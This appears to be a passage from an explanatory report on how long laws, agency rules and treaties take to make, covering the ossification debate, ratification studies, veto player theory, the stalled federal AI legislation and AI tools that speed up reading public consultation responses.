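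The clearest example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets workplace safety rules. The Cato Institute study found that its four major rules took a decade on average, and Public Citizen put the agency's average at 12.5 years. Its rule on silica dust, which damages the lungs of people who cut stone or concrete, took more than 19 years. The agency estimated that the rule would save more than 500 lives a year. Until it took effect, workers were covered by a weaker limit from the early 1970s, so the 19 years measure how long the agency took to strengthen existing law on a known hazard.

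Agencies can write rules much faster when an administration wants them to. Congress passed a large financial reform and a large health insurance reform in 2010, and agencies had finished 61 major rules under the two laws by the end of 2012. The Cato study attributes this speed to political priority. GAO also found that rules with a deadline or the support of managers may move ahead while others wait. Faster work on some rules may slow the rest, because the same staff write both.

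### The dispute over ossification

Many American administrative lawyers believe that rulemaking used to be quicker. They call the slowdown *ossification*, a term that Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, used at a conference in 1990 and the law professor Thomas McGarity popularized in 1992. They say that Congress, presidents and especially the courts kept adding requirements. In the early 1970s, judges began to take a "hard look" at whether an agency had explained its decision, considered alternatives and let the public take part. Agencies responded, they argue, by compiling enormous records to protect their rules from lawsuits, and by delaying, dropping or avoiding rules that the public needed. If they are right, agencies spend part of the rulemaking process on documents that they could produce faster or that courts could stop requiring.

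In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Yackee and Yackee looked for ossification in 2,718 rules from the Department of the Interior, which manages public land and protects endangered species. They compared 1950 to 1975 with the allegedly ossified years from 1976 to 1990. The share of proposals that became final barely changed, from nearly 89% to nearly 88%, though it should have fallen if agencies had begun to give up on difficult rules.

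Yackee and Yackee's figures show that rulemaking at the department clearly slowed. In the earlier period, the department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of the proposal and about 90% within a year. In the later period, it finished only about 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and needed roughly two years to reach 90%. Yackee and Yackee still judge the evidence for a serious or widespread problem to be fairly weak, because most rules took less than a year. They note that McGarity himself had described one to two years as normal for the Federal Trade Commission's first general rules in the 1960s. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much delay counts as a problem.

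Pierce, a law professor who had long accepted the ossification thesis, replied that the study could not test it. He argued that the thesis concerns controversial, high-stakes rules, of which agencies issue only about a hundred a year. That is about 5% of the yearly total, which GAO puts at more than 2,000 final rules. Most of the rules in the Interior study were minor, and he agrees that agencies can issue those quickly. He also objected to measuring time from the proposal, since agencies do much of their defensive work before that. He thought 1976 was the wrong dividing line, because courts had begun to burden agencies well before then and the Supreme Court had removed some of the burdens in 1973 and 1978.

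The first two objections are strong, and Yackee and Yackee acknowledge both limits. They also accept that their data cannot include rules that an agency never dared to propose. But Pierce's own evidence is thin. He concedes that most studies of major rules had looked at only one or a few rules, and calls this a major gap in knowledge. He estimates that rules the Interior Department finished within two years of the proposal took six to eight years in all. He gets that figure by applying the ratio from Wagner's 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution to a department whose rules were mostly simpler.

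The Cato Institute study partly fills the gap by covering 361 rules of roughly the size Pierce had in mind. Its median of 13 months counts against the view that major rules generally take many years. But a rule can have large economic effects without being controversial, and agencies may have worked on some of these rules long before listing them. The study also has no data from before 2005, so it can't show whether major rules have slowed since the 1970s. A 1992 study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong examined one suspected cause of delay, White House review. They found hardly any link between it and how long 150 EPA rules took, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

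Public Citizen reported signs of a more recent slowdown. Economically significant rules finished in 2015 took an average of 3.4 years, and those finished in the first part of 2016 took 3.8 years, compared with 2.4 years over the whole period. But those were the last two years of Barack Obama's presidency, and Tanglis found that rules finished around the end of the two previous presidencies had also taken longer than usual. Some of the increase may therefore come from agencies completing old projects before a new president took office.

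The most recent rules in these start-to-finish studies date from 2016. Liu's *Rulemakers' Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies* uses federal data up to 2023, but it measures how many proposals became final and how often agencies missed their timetables or withdrew rules, not how long each rule took. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2022) calls the evidence on ossification mixed and offers another explanation for a fall in the number of new rules: agencies have been combining related changes into larger rules. In that case, each rule could take longer even if agencies produced as much regulation as before.

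Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 heads of agencies in all 50 states. The answers suggest that state agencies issue many rules and do so quickly, despite facing many of the same procedural requirements as federal agencies. However, these are self-reports, and officials may remember routine rules better than the ones they gave up on.

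## How long do treaties take?

If one country bans a dangerous virus, a laboratory in another can still make it, and an outbreak can cross the border. Governments that want one rule to bind many countries usually need a treaty, which involves four intervals:

1. Governments agree to negotiate.
2. Negotiators agree on a text.
3. Enough states ratify the text for it to enter into force.
4. The states that matter most join, such as those that own the weapons or make the chemicals.

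These intervals can differ greatly in length. The high seas treaty protects marine life in waters beyond any country's control. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly set up a working group on the subject in November 2004, but did not decide to hold a formal treaty conference until December 2017. The conference first met in September 2018 and settled the text four and a half years later, in March 2023. According to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*, states could sign from 20 September 2023, and the sixtieth ratification came on 19 September 2025. The treaty took effect 120 days later, on 17 January 2026. The whole process took 21 years, and governments spent 13 of them deciding whether to negotiate a treaty. Measuring from the conference's formal adoption of the text in June 2023 would give only 31 months.

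Even then, the treaty did not immediately protect any part of the ocean. The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?* reported that the parties could not approve the first protected areas before their second conference, because the scientific body that must review proposals did not yet exist. The first conference is due to open on 11 January 2027.

The fourth interval has not ended. China and Japan had ratified the treaty by the time it took effect, but the United States has signed but not ratified it. allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026) counted 104 parties in late October 2026. States that wanted a vote when the first conference opened had to ratify by 12 December. Peru signed in June 2025, but its Senate had still not approved the treaty on 1 December, according to La República's *Tratado de Alta Mar* (2026).

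South Africa signed in the same month as Peru, and the treaty then spent more than a year with the Cabinet. Daily Maverick's *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas* (2026) quotes Andrew de Blocq, a member of the parliamentary committee that must consider it next, as saying that nobody had explained the delay. He expected the committee stage to take some months because the committee's 2026 schedule was already full. South Africa had helped to negotiate the treaty and publicly urged others to ratify it quickly, which suggests that much of the wait had little to do with opposition to the treaty.

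### The yearly chance of ratification

Researchers who study ratification often use a *hazard rate*, which is the chance that a country that has not yet ratified a treaty will do so in a given year. "Hazard" is a statistical term here and does not refer to danger. Suppose 100 countries could join a treaty. If ten ratify in the first year, the hazard rate is 10%. If nine of the remaining 90 ratify in the second year, the rate is still 10%, although fewer countries joined. The method can include countries that have not ratified by the end of the study, which an average of completed ratification times leaves out.

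One study applied this method to 255 environmental treaties that opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000. A country's chance of ratifying a given treaty was 1.8% in the year the treaty opened and 2.3% in each of the next two years. The chance fell to about 1% a year from the fourth year after opening, and was close to zero after about 15 years. Even at a steady 2% a year, it would take about 34 years for half of all countries to join.

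The decline could occur even if no government changed its mind, because the keenest countries ratify first, leaving a lower average chance among those that remain. The rates are low partly because many of the treaties, though formally open to every country, mainly concerned one region. A landlocked state, for example, has little reason to join an agreement on pollution along the coasts of the north-east Atlantic.

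On average, these treaties had three ratifications after one year, eight after two and 17 after five. The high seas treaty was exceptionally quick by comparison, with 60 ratifications two years after it opened for signature.

The study also found that, other things being equal, a country was less likely to ratify a treaty in any given year after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro than before it. Meanwhile, the number of new treaties was growing, from 52 in the 1970s to 66 in the 1980s and 84 between 1990 and 2000. Governments may have had more treaties than they could process, which would fit the premise that lawmakers can handle only so many hazards at once. But the researchers did not test that explanation, and later treaties may instead have required more of the countries that joined.

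Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, reports that 61 environmental treaties took an average of 4.2 years from adoption to bind a given party, based on 31 European parties. This average is probably too low for environmental treaties in general, because it covers only treaties that had entered into force and only the parties that had accepted them. For example, it excludes the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, which had still not taken effect in June 1992. Treaties on the atmosphere took an average of 2.5 years, and those on river and sea pollution took 5.2. Korula suggests that the atmospheric treaties benefited from more media coverage, campaigning and scientific advice.

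The times vary even more in *Environmental ratification moves* (2024), which covers 51 treaties adopted between 1958 and 2018. Among states that ratified the Paris Agreement on climate change, the median time from adoption to ratification was 328 days. For a 1997 convention on shared rivers, it was 4,812 days, or about 13 years. Most states had ratified fewer than half of the 51 treaties.

### Why some states take longer

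A treaty between two countries should be easier to bring into force than one that needs dozens of ratifications. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) examined 2,595 bilateral investment treaties from 1959 to 2007, which protect each country's companies when they invest in the other. The treaties had much the same structure and basic provisions, so differences in content were less likely to explain differences in speed.

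By 2007, 2,030 of these treaties (78%) had entered into force, more than 90% of them within five years of signature. About 60% of the rest had been signed more than five years earlier. France and Chad signed one in 1960 that was still not in force 47 years later. Brazil signed 14 in the 1990s and ratified none of them.

Haftel and Thompson scored each country's legal requirements from zero, where the government could ratify without the legislature, to three, where it needed more than a simple majority in at least one chamber. For each treaty, they used the higher of the two countries' scores, because the treaty could not take effect until both had ratified. Greater legal hurdles delayed ratification. Broader political constraints, such as the number of domestic bodies that could block a change of policy, delayed it only under some conditions. Ratification came sooner where politics was more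 open and predictable, and where governments were better able to foresee obstacles, perhaps because they avoided signing treaties that would be hard to ratify.

Diplomats' enthusiasm for a treaty doesn't reliably predict how soon their country will ratify it. In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz studied 52 worldwide treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. States that took a larger part in the negotiations were more likely to sign, but not necessarily to ratify. Elsig and Milewicz argue that negotiators become attached to a text they helped to write, but have little influence over its ratification at home.

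They give the example of a 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of signatories rose from 42 to 131, but many of those states took a long time to ratify it. The convention needed only 22 ratifications, so it could take effect quickly, in April 2002, but it did not bind the states that had yet to ratify. A state that has only signed a treaty must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry out the treaty's specific duties.

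The research most relevant to dangerous weapons is *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (2024), which covers 1976 to 2020. States joined more slowly when a treaty imposed stronger obligations and when they had a rival state. They joined faster when the treaty's terms were more precise and when it gave more power to an international body. Negotiators can therefore speed up ratification by writing clearer rules or by demanding less, though demanding less may leave the hazard poorly controlled.

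### Six treaties compared

The table shows how far six well-known treaties had got by 1 December 2026:

| Treaty | Text adopted | Entry into force | Time between | Required for entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | September 1992 | April 1997 | 56 months | 65 ratifications |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Not yet | More than 30 years so far | Ratification by 44 named states |
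| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | 86 months | 55 states, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions |
| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | 11 months | 55 states with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions |
| High seas treaty | June 2023 | January 2026 | 31 months | 60 ratifications |
| Pandemic Agreement | May 2025, without an annex | Not yet | 18 months so far | A finished annex, then 60 ratifications |

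Kyoto and Paris both dealt with climate change and had similar thresholds, but Kyoto took nearly eight times as long to enter into force. Kyoto set binding emission limits for industrialised countries. The United States, the largest emitter among them, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. The others could then hardly reach the 55% threshold without Russia, which ratified in late 2004. According to *Environmental ratification moves*, Russia reportedly used its ratification to bargain for membership of the World Trade Organization.

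Under the Paris Agreement, each state sets its own emissions target, and the US president could accept the agreement without a Senate vote. Both differences made it easier to join, so the contrast doesn't show that governments had learned to make equally demanding climate law eight times faster.

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed a set number of ratifications to take effect, but they could come from any states. The United States ratified four days before it took effect, and Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile, joined about six months after. Negotiators of the nuclear test ban instead required ratification by 44 specific states that had nuclear weapons or the potential to make them. This avoided a treaty that would bind only states with nothing to test, but it let any one of the 44 keep the treaty from taking effect.

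The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body where states negotiated the nuclear test ban, could adopt a text only by consensus, and talks ended in August 1996 without one. States got around this through the UN General Assembly, which adopted the treaty by a vote the following month (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The vote didn't oblige any state to ratify the treaty, though. President Clinton signed it for the United States but couldn't get the 67 Senate votes he needed.

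Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the test ban treaty's total to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). That is nearly three times the number the high seas treaty needed, but the test ban treaty still lacks nine of the 44 states it needs to take effect, including the United States, China and India. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

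Governments have nevertheless carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. The treaty may have discouraged testing even though it is not in force, but most nuclear powers had their own reasons to stop, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

The Pandemic Agreement cannot take effect until countries finish an annex to it. The World Health Organization (WHO) decided to start negotiations in December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its members adopted the main agreement in May 2025. They left the hardest part for the annex, which is meant to ensure that countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments.

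States cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish this annex (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). They missed the original target of May 2026. Ramakrishnan, who writes for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) that members still disagreed in September over which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and sequence databases should take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. By 13 November, the target was May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even if members meet it, ratification will begin only then, five and a half years after they agreed to negotiate.

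### Changing a treaty without a new ratification

States can avoid some of these delays if the original treaty includes a quicker way to change it. They ratify the procedure once, and later decisions under it can bind them without another vote in every legislature. A legislature does something similar when it delegates power to an agency.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members agreed in advance that they could *adjust* the limits on chemicals already covered. They had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, two-thirds of those voting could decide for everyone, provided that they accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption of those chemicals. An adjustment took effect six months after the members received official notice, even for those who had voted against it.

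In London in June 1990, they used this power to require a complete phase-out by 2000, instead of the planned 50% cut, of the main chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The change bound every member from March 1991, a little over eight months later.

At the same meeting, the members decided to control more chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Adjustments could not add chemicals to the protocol, so this required an amendment, which needed 20 ratifications. The amendment took effect 25 months later, in August 1992, and bound only the states that had ratified it. Much the same governments made both decisions in the same week, so this is an unusually good comparison of the two procedures. Adjustment was faster but worked only for chemicals the governments had already agreed to control, so a newly discovered hazard would usually have needed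 an amendment.

The Chemical Weapons Convention can cover new substances more easily. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chemicals first made after states ratified it. Its *schedules* list particular chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Under a procedure that states accepted when they joined, a member can propose a change to the schedules, and a 41-member executive council makes a recommendation. If the council supports the change and no state objects within 90 days, it is approved. If any state objects, all the members decide at a conference. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the members receive notice of it.

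The members first changed the schedules after an attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists developed. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents later that year, and Russia then made its own proposal. The members adopted both proposals in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The simplified procedure saved the members a round of ratifications. But a Russian chemist had publicly revealed the Novichok programme in the early 1990s, before the convention was in force, and for two decades the members did not use the procedure to add these agents.

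A third method is to let an amendment bind every member that does not reject it in time. WHO's constitution, which states must accept to become members, lets the World Health Assembly adopt rules this way on certain subjects, including measures to stop disease from spreading between countries. In June 2024, the Assembly amended the International Health Regulations, which govern how states report and respond to outbreaks. Members had ten months from official notice to reject the amendments, which took effect in September 2025, about 15 months after adoption.

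These amendments were quicker to bring into force than the Pandemic Agreement, but they were also easier to settle. WHO's members negotiated the two alongside each other and left the dispute over pathogens and vaccines mainly to the agreement. Because members can refuse amendments, these took effect on schedule without binding the United States, which rejected them in July 2025 and has many of the world's leading laboratories and vaccine makers.

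## Is the delay caused by procedure or by disagreement?

The time it takes to make a law has four parts:

1. *Working time*, when people gather evidence, analyse options and draft the text.
2. *Required waiting periods*, such as the weeks an agency must leave for public comments.
3. *Queueing time*, when a finished bill waits for a committee or chamber to find room on its agenda.
4. *Bargaining time*, when the people who must agree to the law look for a version they can all accept.

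Only working time consists mainly of tasks that a machine could do faster. Software can't shorten a 60-day comment period. Better tools might shorten the queue by helping a committee finish each bill sooner, but members might then introduce more bills. Bargaining involves some analysis, such as working out what an offer would cost, but much of it is waiting for somebody to give way.

Official records rarely separate delay caused by procedure cleanly from delay caused by disagreement. A sponsor may leave a bill in the queue while she collects votes for it, and the record will show only that the bill was waiting. Separating the two is still worth attempting because the remedies differ. A legislature can cut waiting periods and reorganise its agenda by changing its own rules. New rules will reduce delay from disagreement only if they change who has to agree.

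### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory of lawmaking around the *veto player*, a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis explains that a constitution creates some veto players, such as the US House, Senate and president, while others are parties that a coalition government needs for its majority. Each veto player has a preferred policy and will accept any change that brings the law closer to that policy. The changes that all of them would accept form the *winset*.

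Suppose lawmakers are considering a limit on a toxic solvent. They rate its strictness from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a total ban), and the present law is at 2. A House that would like a 6 is four points away from what it wants, so it prefers anything between 2 and 10 to the present law. The same reasoning gives the other ranges:

| Veto player | Preferred limit | Limits it would accept instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|
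| House | 6 | Between 2 and 10 |
| Senate | 5 | Between 2 and 8 |
| A moderate president | 3 | Between 2 and 4 |
| A president opposed to regulation | 1 | Between 0 and 2 |

If agreement between the House and Senate were enough, they could choose any limit between 2 and 8. Adding the moderate president shrinks the range to between 2 and 4. With the president opposed to regulation instead, the law stays at 2, because the two chambers will accept only a stricter limit and the president only a looser one.

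The distance between veto players matters more than their number. With the moderate president in office, removing the Senate's veto would change nothing, because any limit that suits both a House at 6 and a president at 3 also suits a Senate at 5. Two veto players with opposite views may never change a law that ten with similar views might change easily.

A faster procedure can't help when the winset is empty, meaning that no change is acceptable to everyone whose agreement is required. Even if the committee finished its hearings in a day and a machine drafted the bill in a minute, the president would still refuse every limit that the chambers would pass. Tsebelis (2002) similarly argues in *Veto Players* that the power to make proposals is considerable when many changes are acceptable but useless when none are.

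Negotiators can sometimes fill an empty winset by adding a second issue. Suppose the bill could also compensate the solvent's makers, also on a scale from 0 to 10. The makers now get nothing, which suits the House and Senate, but the president wants them to get 3. Suppose too that each player judges a package by its straight-line distance from the player's ideal. A limit of 3 with compensation of 2 reduces the House's distance from 4 to about 3.6, the Senate's from 3 to 2.8 and the president's from 3.2 to 2.2. All three now prefer the package to the present law, although they could not agree on any change to the limit alone.

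Real chambers are groups whose majorities can shift, so small changes may pass where three individuals would be deadlocked. Tsebelis suggests that this is why President Clinton's ambitious health plan failed while smaller changes later passed. He takes no position on whether laws should be easy to change, since people who like the current law will want it to be hard to change. The law often has no specific rule for a new hazard, so each veto makes it harder to add one, but once lawmakers ban the hazard, the same vetoes make the ban harder to repeal.

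The theory predicts how far a policy can move but not how long that will take. Researchers who use bill duration to test it have to assume that finding an acceptable change takes longer when fewer changes are acceptable. Many of these studies also leave out failed bills, so they understate how much disagreement matters.

### Waiting for room on the agenda

Borghetto (2012), in *Legislative processes as sequences*, timed 1,486 ordinary Italian laws passed between 1987 and 2008, excluding budgets, constitutional changes and other laws with special timetables. Both chambers of parliament must pass the same text, so a bill may go back and forth between them.

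| Stage | Average days |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the speaker to assign the bill to a committee | 46 |
| Waiting for the committee to begin discussing it | 107 |
| In committee | 146 |
| On the floor of the first chamber | 32 |
| In the second chamber and any further readings | 160 |

On average, a bill waited 153 days before anyone in parliament formally discussed it, which is about 31% of the total time and nearly half of the time in the first chamber. The total share of time spent queueing must be larger, because bills queue again in the second chamber and may sit untouched between committee meetings. A broader study of more than 3,000 Italian laws from the same years concluded that successful proposals spent most of their time waiting for room on the agenda. Among ordinary laws, it found no link between how much consensus a law had and how long it took.

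The length of a law explains little about how long it took to pass. Borghetto sorted the laws into 13 groups by where they had spent their time. One group of 150 laws took 14 weeks on average and another of 127 took 172 weeks, yet in both groups the average law was about 2,700 words long. A few huge emergency laws on the economy raise the average length in the faster group, so most of its laws were probably shorter. But parliament was able to pass even those huge laws quickly when it had to.

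The slowest group contained 80 laws, which took nearly three and a half years on average. They waited about 84 weeks for a committee to start discussing them, but needed only about eight weeks after the first chamber had passed them. The government had sponsored six of the 80, and Borghetto thinks most of them weren't a priority for anyone powerful. By contrast, a group of 108 laws that included major reforms of health care, employment benefits and banking spent an average of 92 weeks in the second chamber and later readings, where the two chambers had to settle their differences.

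Party leaders and committee chairs decide the order of the queue, so the wait is not purely procedural. They can move an urgent bill to the front and leave a troublesome one at the back. Borghetto also suspects that some bills waited while their supporters put together a majority, so some of the 153 days may have been spent bargaining.

These figures leave out the bills that failed. Italian committees never discussed almost 70% of the bills that members and governments introduced between 1996 and 2006, nearly 15,000 in all, so those bills failed without anyone having to vote against them. But many were never serious proposals, because members often introduce bills just to please voters or impress party leaders.

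### Do distant veto players slow bills down?

The evidence from western Europe is mixed. In *The Life and Times of Bills*, Becker and Saalfeld (2004) followed a sample of bills through 17 parliaments, from introduction to promulgation. By Borghetto's account, the bills dealt with working conditions, working hours and social security. Having more parties in government, or parties that were further apart, did not slow the process as a whole, but it sped up some stages and slowed others. Becker and Saalfeld also noticed that bills lost a lot of time waiting between stages.

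In *Veto Players and Welfare State Change*, Däubler argues that disagreement affects government bills and private members' bills differently. Becker and Saalfeld had assumed that it affects both in the same way. Däubler compared cabinet bills with bills that members of the governing parties introduced themselves, looking at pensions, benefits and other social entitlements in Germany, Belgium and the United Kingdom from the late 1980s to the early 2000s.

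As Tsebelis would predict, the members' bills took longer when the government had more parties, when those parties were further apart, and when the opposition controlled a second chamber whose approval the bill needed. None of these factors affected the cabinet's bills, 96% of which passed, compared with 25% of the members' bills.

Däubler suggests that cabinets settle their conflicts before they introduce a bill and avoid introducing bills that would run into trouble. If so, disagreement delays cabinet bills too, but the delay happens in private meetings before the bill is introduced and isn't counted in the official duration. Däubler had no data on those meetings, so this explanation remains a plausible guess. It would help explain Becker and Saalfeld's weak results.

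Even some cabinet bills slow down when coalition partners disagree. Borghetto cites a study by Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg of government bills in Germany and the Netherlands between 1982 and 1994. Bills took longer when the drafting minister's party was further from a coalition partner on the issue. Distance from the opposition made no difference, perhaps because the governing parties could pass bills without its support. Martin and Vanberg think coalition partners used the extra time to check that the minister had kept to the coalition's deal.

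The EU provides the clearest support for Tsebelis. Drüner (2018) compared two ways of measuring conflict there and found that winset size strongly and systematically influenced decision-making. Kirpsza (2022), in *Time is of the essence*, examined 599 controversial acts that the Commission proposed and the EU adopted between 1999 and 2009 under *co-decision*, the older name for the ordinary legislative procedure. The acts took longer when the lead negotiators for the Parliament and the Council were further apart ideologically. They took less time when they were urgent or a European election was approaching.

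Urgency makes delay worse for everyone, so negotiators may accept terms they would otherwise reject, even though the number of formal steps stays the same. Kirpsza also found that trades within a single proposal sped up agreement, while deals that linked several proposals slowed it. Adding an issue may make agreement possible, as compensation does in the solvent example, but it also gives negotiators more to settle.

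### Does procedure create disagreement?

Procedure may itself create conflict, because each extra step gives opponents another place to obstruct a bill. Some of the best evidence comes from Brazil's Congress. Hiroi and Renno (2017), in *Meaning of Time*, followed 1,437 proposals that presidents sent to Congress between 1988 and 2012. They treated amendments and votes on a bill's content as signs of disagreement about policy, and demands to check that enough members were present or to take a bill off the day's agenda as signs of a wider political conflict. If a bill showed neither kind of sign, Congress may simply have neglected it.

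Hiroi and Renno conclude that political conflict was as important a source of delay as disagreement about policy. A party in the president's coalition might obstruct a bill it had no objection to because it wanted more government jobs or money. Such a party can use delay to bargain only because the rules let it hold up bills. Veto player theory, which places people according to the policies they want, doesn't easily capture this behaviour. Hiroi and Renno describe patterns and leave the test of causes to later work, but their data suggest that procedure can create further disputes.

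Changing who must agree can have large effects. Until the 1980s, governments in what is now the EU normally had to agree unanimously. The Single European Act, signed in 1986 and in force from 1987, introduced *qualified majority voting*, in which a large enough majority can outvote the rest. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the members completed their single market within five years.

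However, the governments had accepted majority voting partly because they wanted a single market, so some of the later speed may have come from that agreement rather than from the new rule. Studies of many EU laws still link majority voting to faster decisions. König (2007) examined every Commission proposal from 1984 to 1999 and found that majority voting made decisions easier, while involving the European Parliament made them take modestly longer. But he also found that EU lawmaking slowed significantly over the period, despite the greater use of majority voting.

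A reform that removes a veto may succeed even if it adds steps. When President Mitterrand faced a hostile right-wing majority in the French parliament, the government tried to change the law through ordinances, which needed his signature. He refused to sign, so the majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. This route involved more debate, but one fewer veto player had to agree.

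Other reforms save time without removing any vetoes. Since 2007, groups of three governments that hold the Council's presidency in turn have had to agree on a common agenda. A study of 1,927 proposals from 2000 to 2012 found that this significantly reduced the time ministers took to reach a first agreement and weakened the effect of political conflict on speed. Better scheduling can therefore help even when the parties disagree, provided there is something they could all accept.

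Procedure and disagreement can combine to cause delay. Däubler found that a second chamber measurably slowed the governing parties' own bills only when the opposition controlled it and its approval was compulsory. In Italy, committees could pass many kinds of law without a vote of the full chamber, and more than three-quarters of the fastest laws passed this way. But the government, a tenth of the chamber or a fifth of the committee could insist on a full vote, so only bills with very broad support could take this route. Much of the route's apparent speed therefore came from agreement on the bills.

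### AI laws in the states and in Congress

California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes on *frontier AI* (the most advanced AI models), but Congress has not. Keith wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on 2 December 2026 that there was still no comprehensive federal AI legislation.

The number of steps can't explain the difference, because each state has two elected chambers and a governor with a veto, much like the House, Senate and president. Divided government can't explain the federal failure either. Democrats held both chambers and the governorship in all three states, and Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency throughout 2025 and 2026. But the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement gave the Democratic minority a say, and both parties had to settle whether a federal law should override state laws (*preemption*),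 a question that no state faces.

In California and New York, governors and legislatures disagreed over AI safety bills even though one party controlled both branches. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one in 2025. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, but the governor didn't sign it until December, after winning changes.

Congress already had many drafts of AI legislation, and a machine that wrote bills faster would have added more. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a new House draft as the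 latest of a growing number. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would let the government stop the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it was to satisfy both technology companies and state lawmakers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. It would have barred states from adding their own duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Technology companies wanted one set of rules for the whole country. Many state lawmakers feared being unable to respond to new dangers, and 203 of them from 42 states had already signed a letter against a three-year freeze in an earlier House draft.

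In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. In terms of the solvent example, she had moved the bill towards what one side wanted and perhaps out of the range the other would accept.

The three states are not typical. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131, or about 12%, became law. Among 50 states, the veto players in a few are likely to agree, while Congress has only one set of veto players. Comparing Congress with three successful states therefore exaggerates how easily states legislate.

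Utah also complicates the contrast. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in a state that Republicans control, proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026 that cleared a House committee without dissent. As Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts, the White House then told the Republican leader of the state Senate in a letter that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there. The White House has no vote in Utah, but its opposition may have had much the same effect as a veto, and a count of the veto players in a constitution would not include it.

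Those who can block federal legislation will soon be further apart politically. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, while the presidency remains Republican. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties support rules for frontier models, but that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats will usually need at least four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. Enacting it will then require either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

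## Can AI speed up deliberation itself?

In the solvent example, every veto player knew what it wanted and what the others would accept. Real lawmakers have to learn this, largely through deliberation, in which people give reasons and may change their minds. Deliberation involves learning what people want, finding terms they accept, and obtaining consent that counts as theirs. A planning officer who reads comments on a housing plan is learning what people want, and a mediator who drafts a compromise is looking for acceptable terms. Neither has obtained consent, which takes a vote, a signature or some other act that people will stand by.

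### Reading comments faster

Public consultations provide the clearest measurements of time saved. The British government's tool Consult sorts responses by theme. According to *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a UK government publication, it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human experts almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult because it had two chances to match. On a standard measure that compares one pair at a time, Consult still scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, slightly above the 0.74 between human reviewers.

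The UK government projects that its Consult tool could save 75,000 days of work a year across about 500 consultations, or 150 days for each. These are days of staff time, so ten people sharing the work on one consultation would save three weeks. The tool still had a waiting list in July 2026. The government plans to make it available across government in 2027 (*Consult*, 2026).

English councils have tested a similar tool, PlanAI, on comments about local development plans. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the housing and planning ministry (MHCLG), reports that the first trial cut analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes and that five more authorities achieved gains of around 90%. But some of them needed two to three weeks to redact responses, format the data and rerun the tool until the results were usable. Officers normally spend weeks reading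 and sorting comments, according to MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), so preparation may cancel out much of the time saved until councils have more practice.

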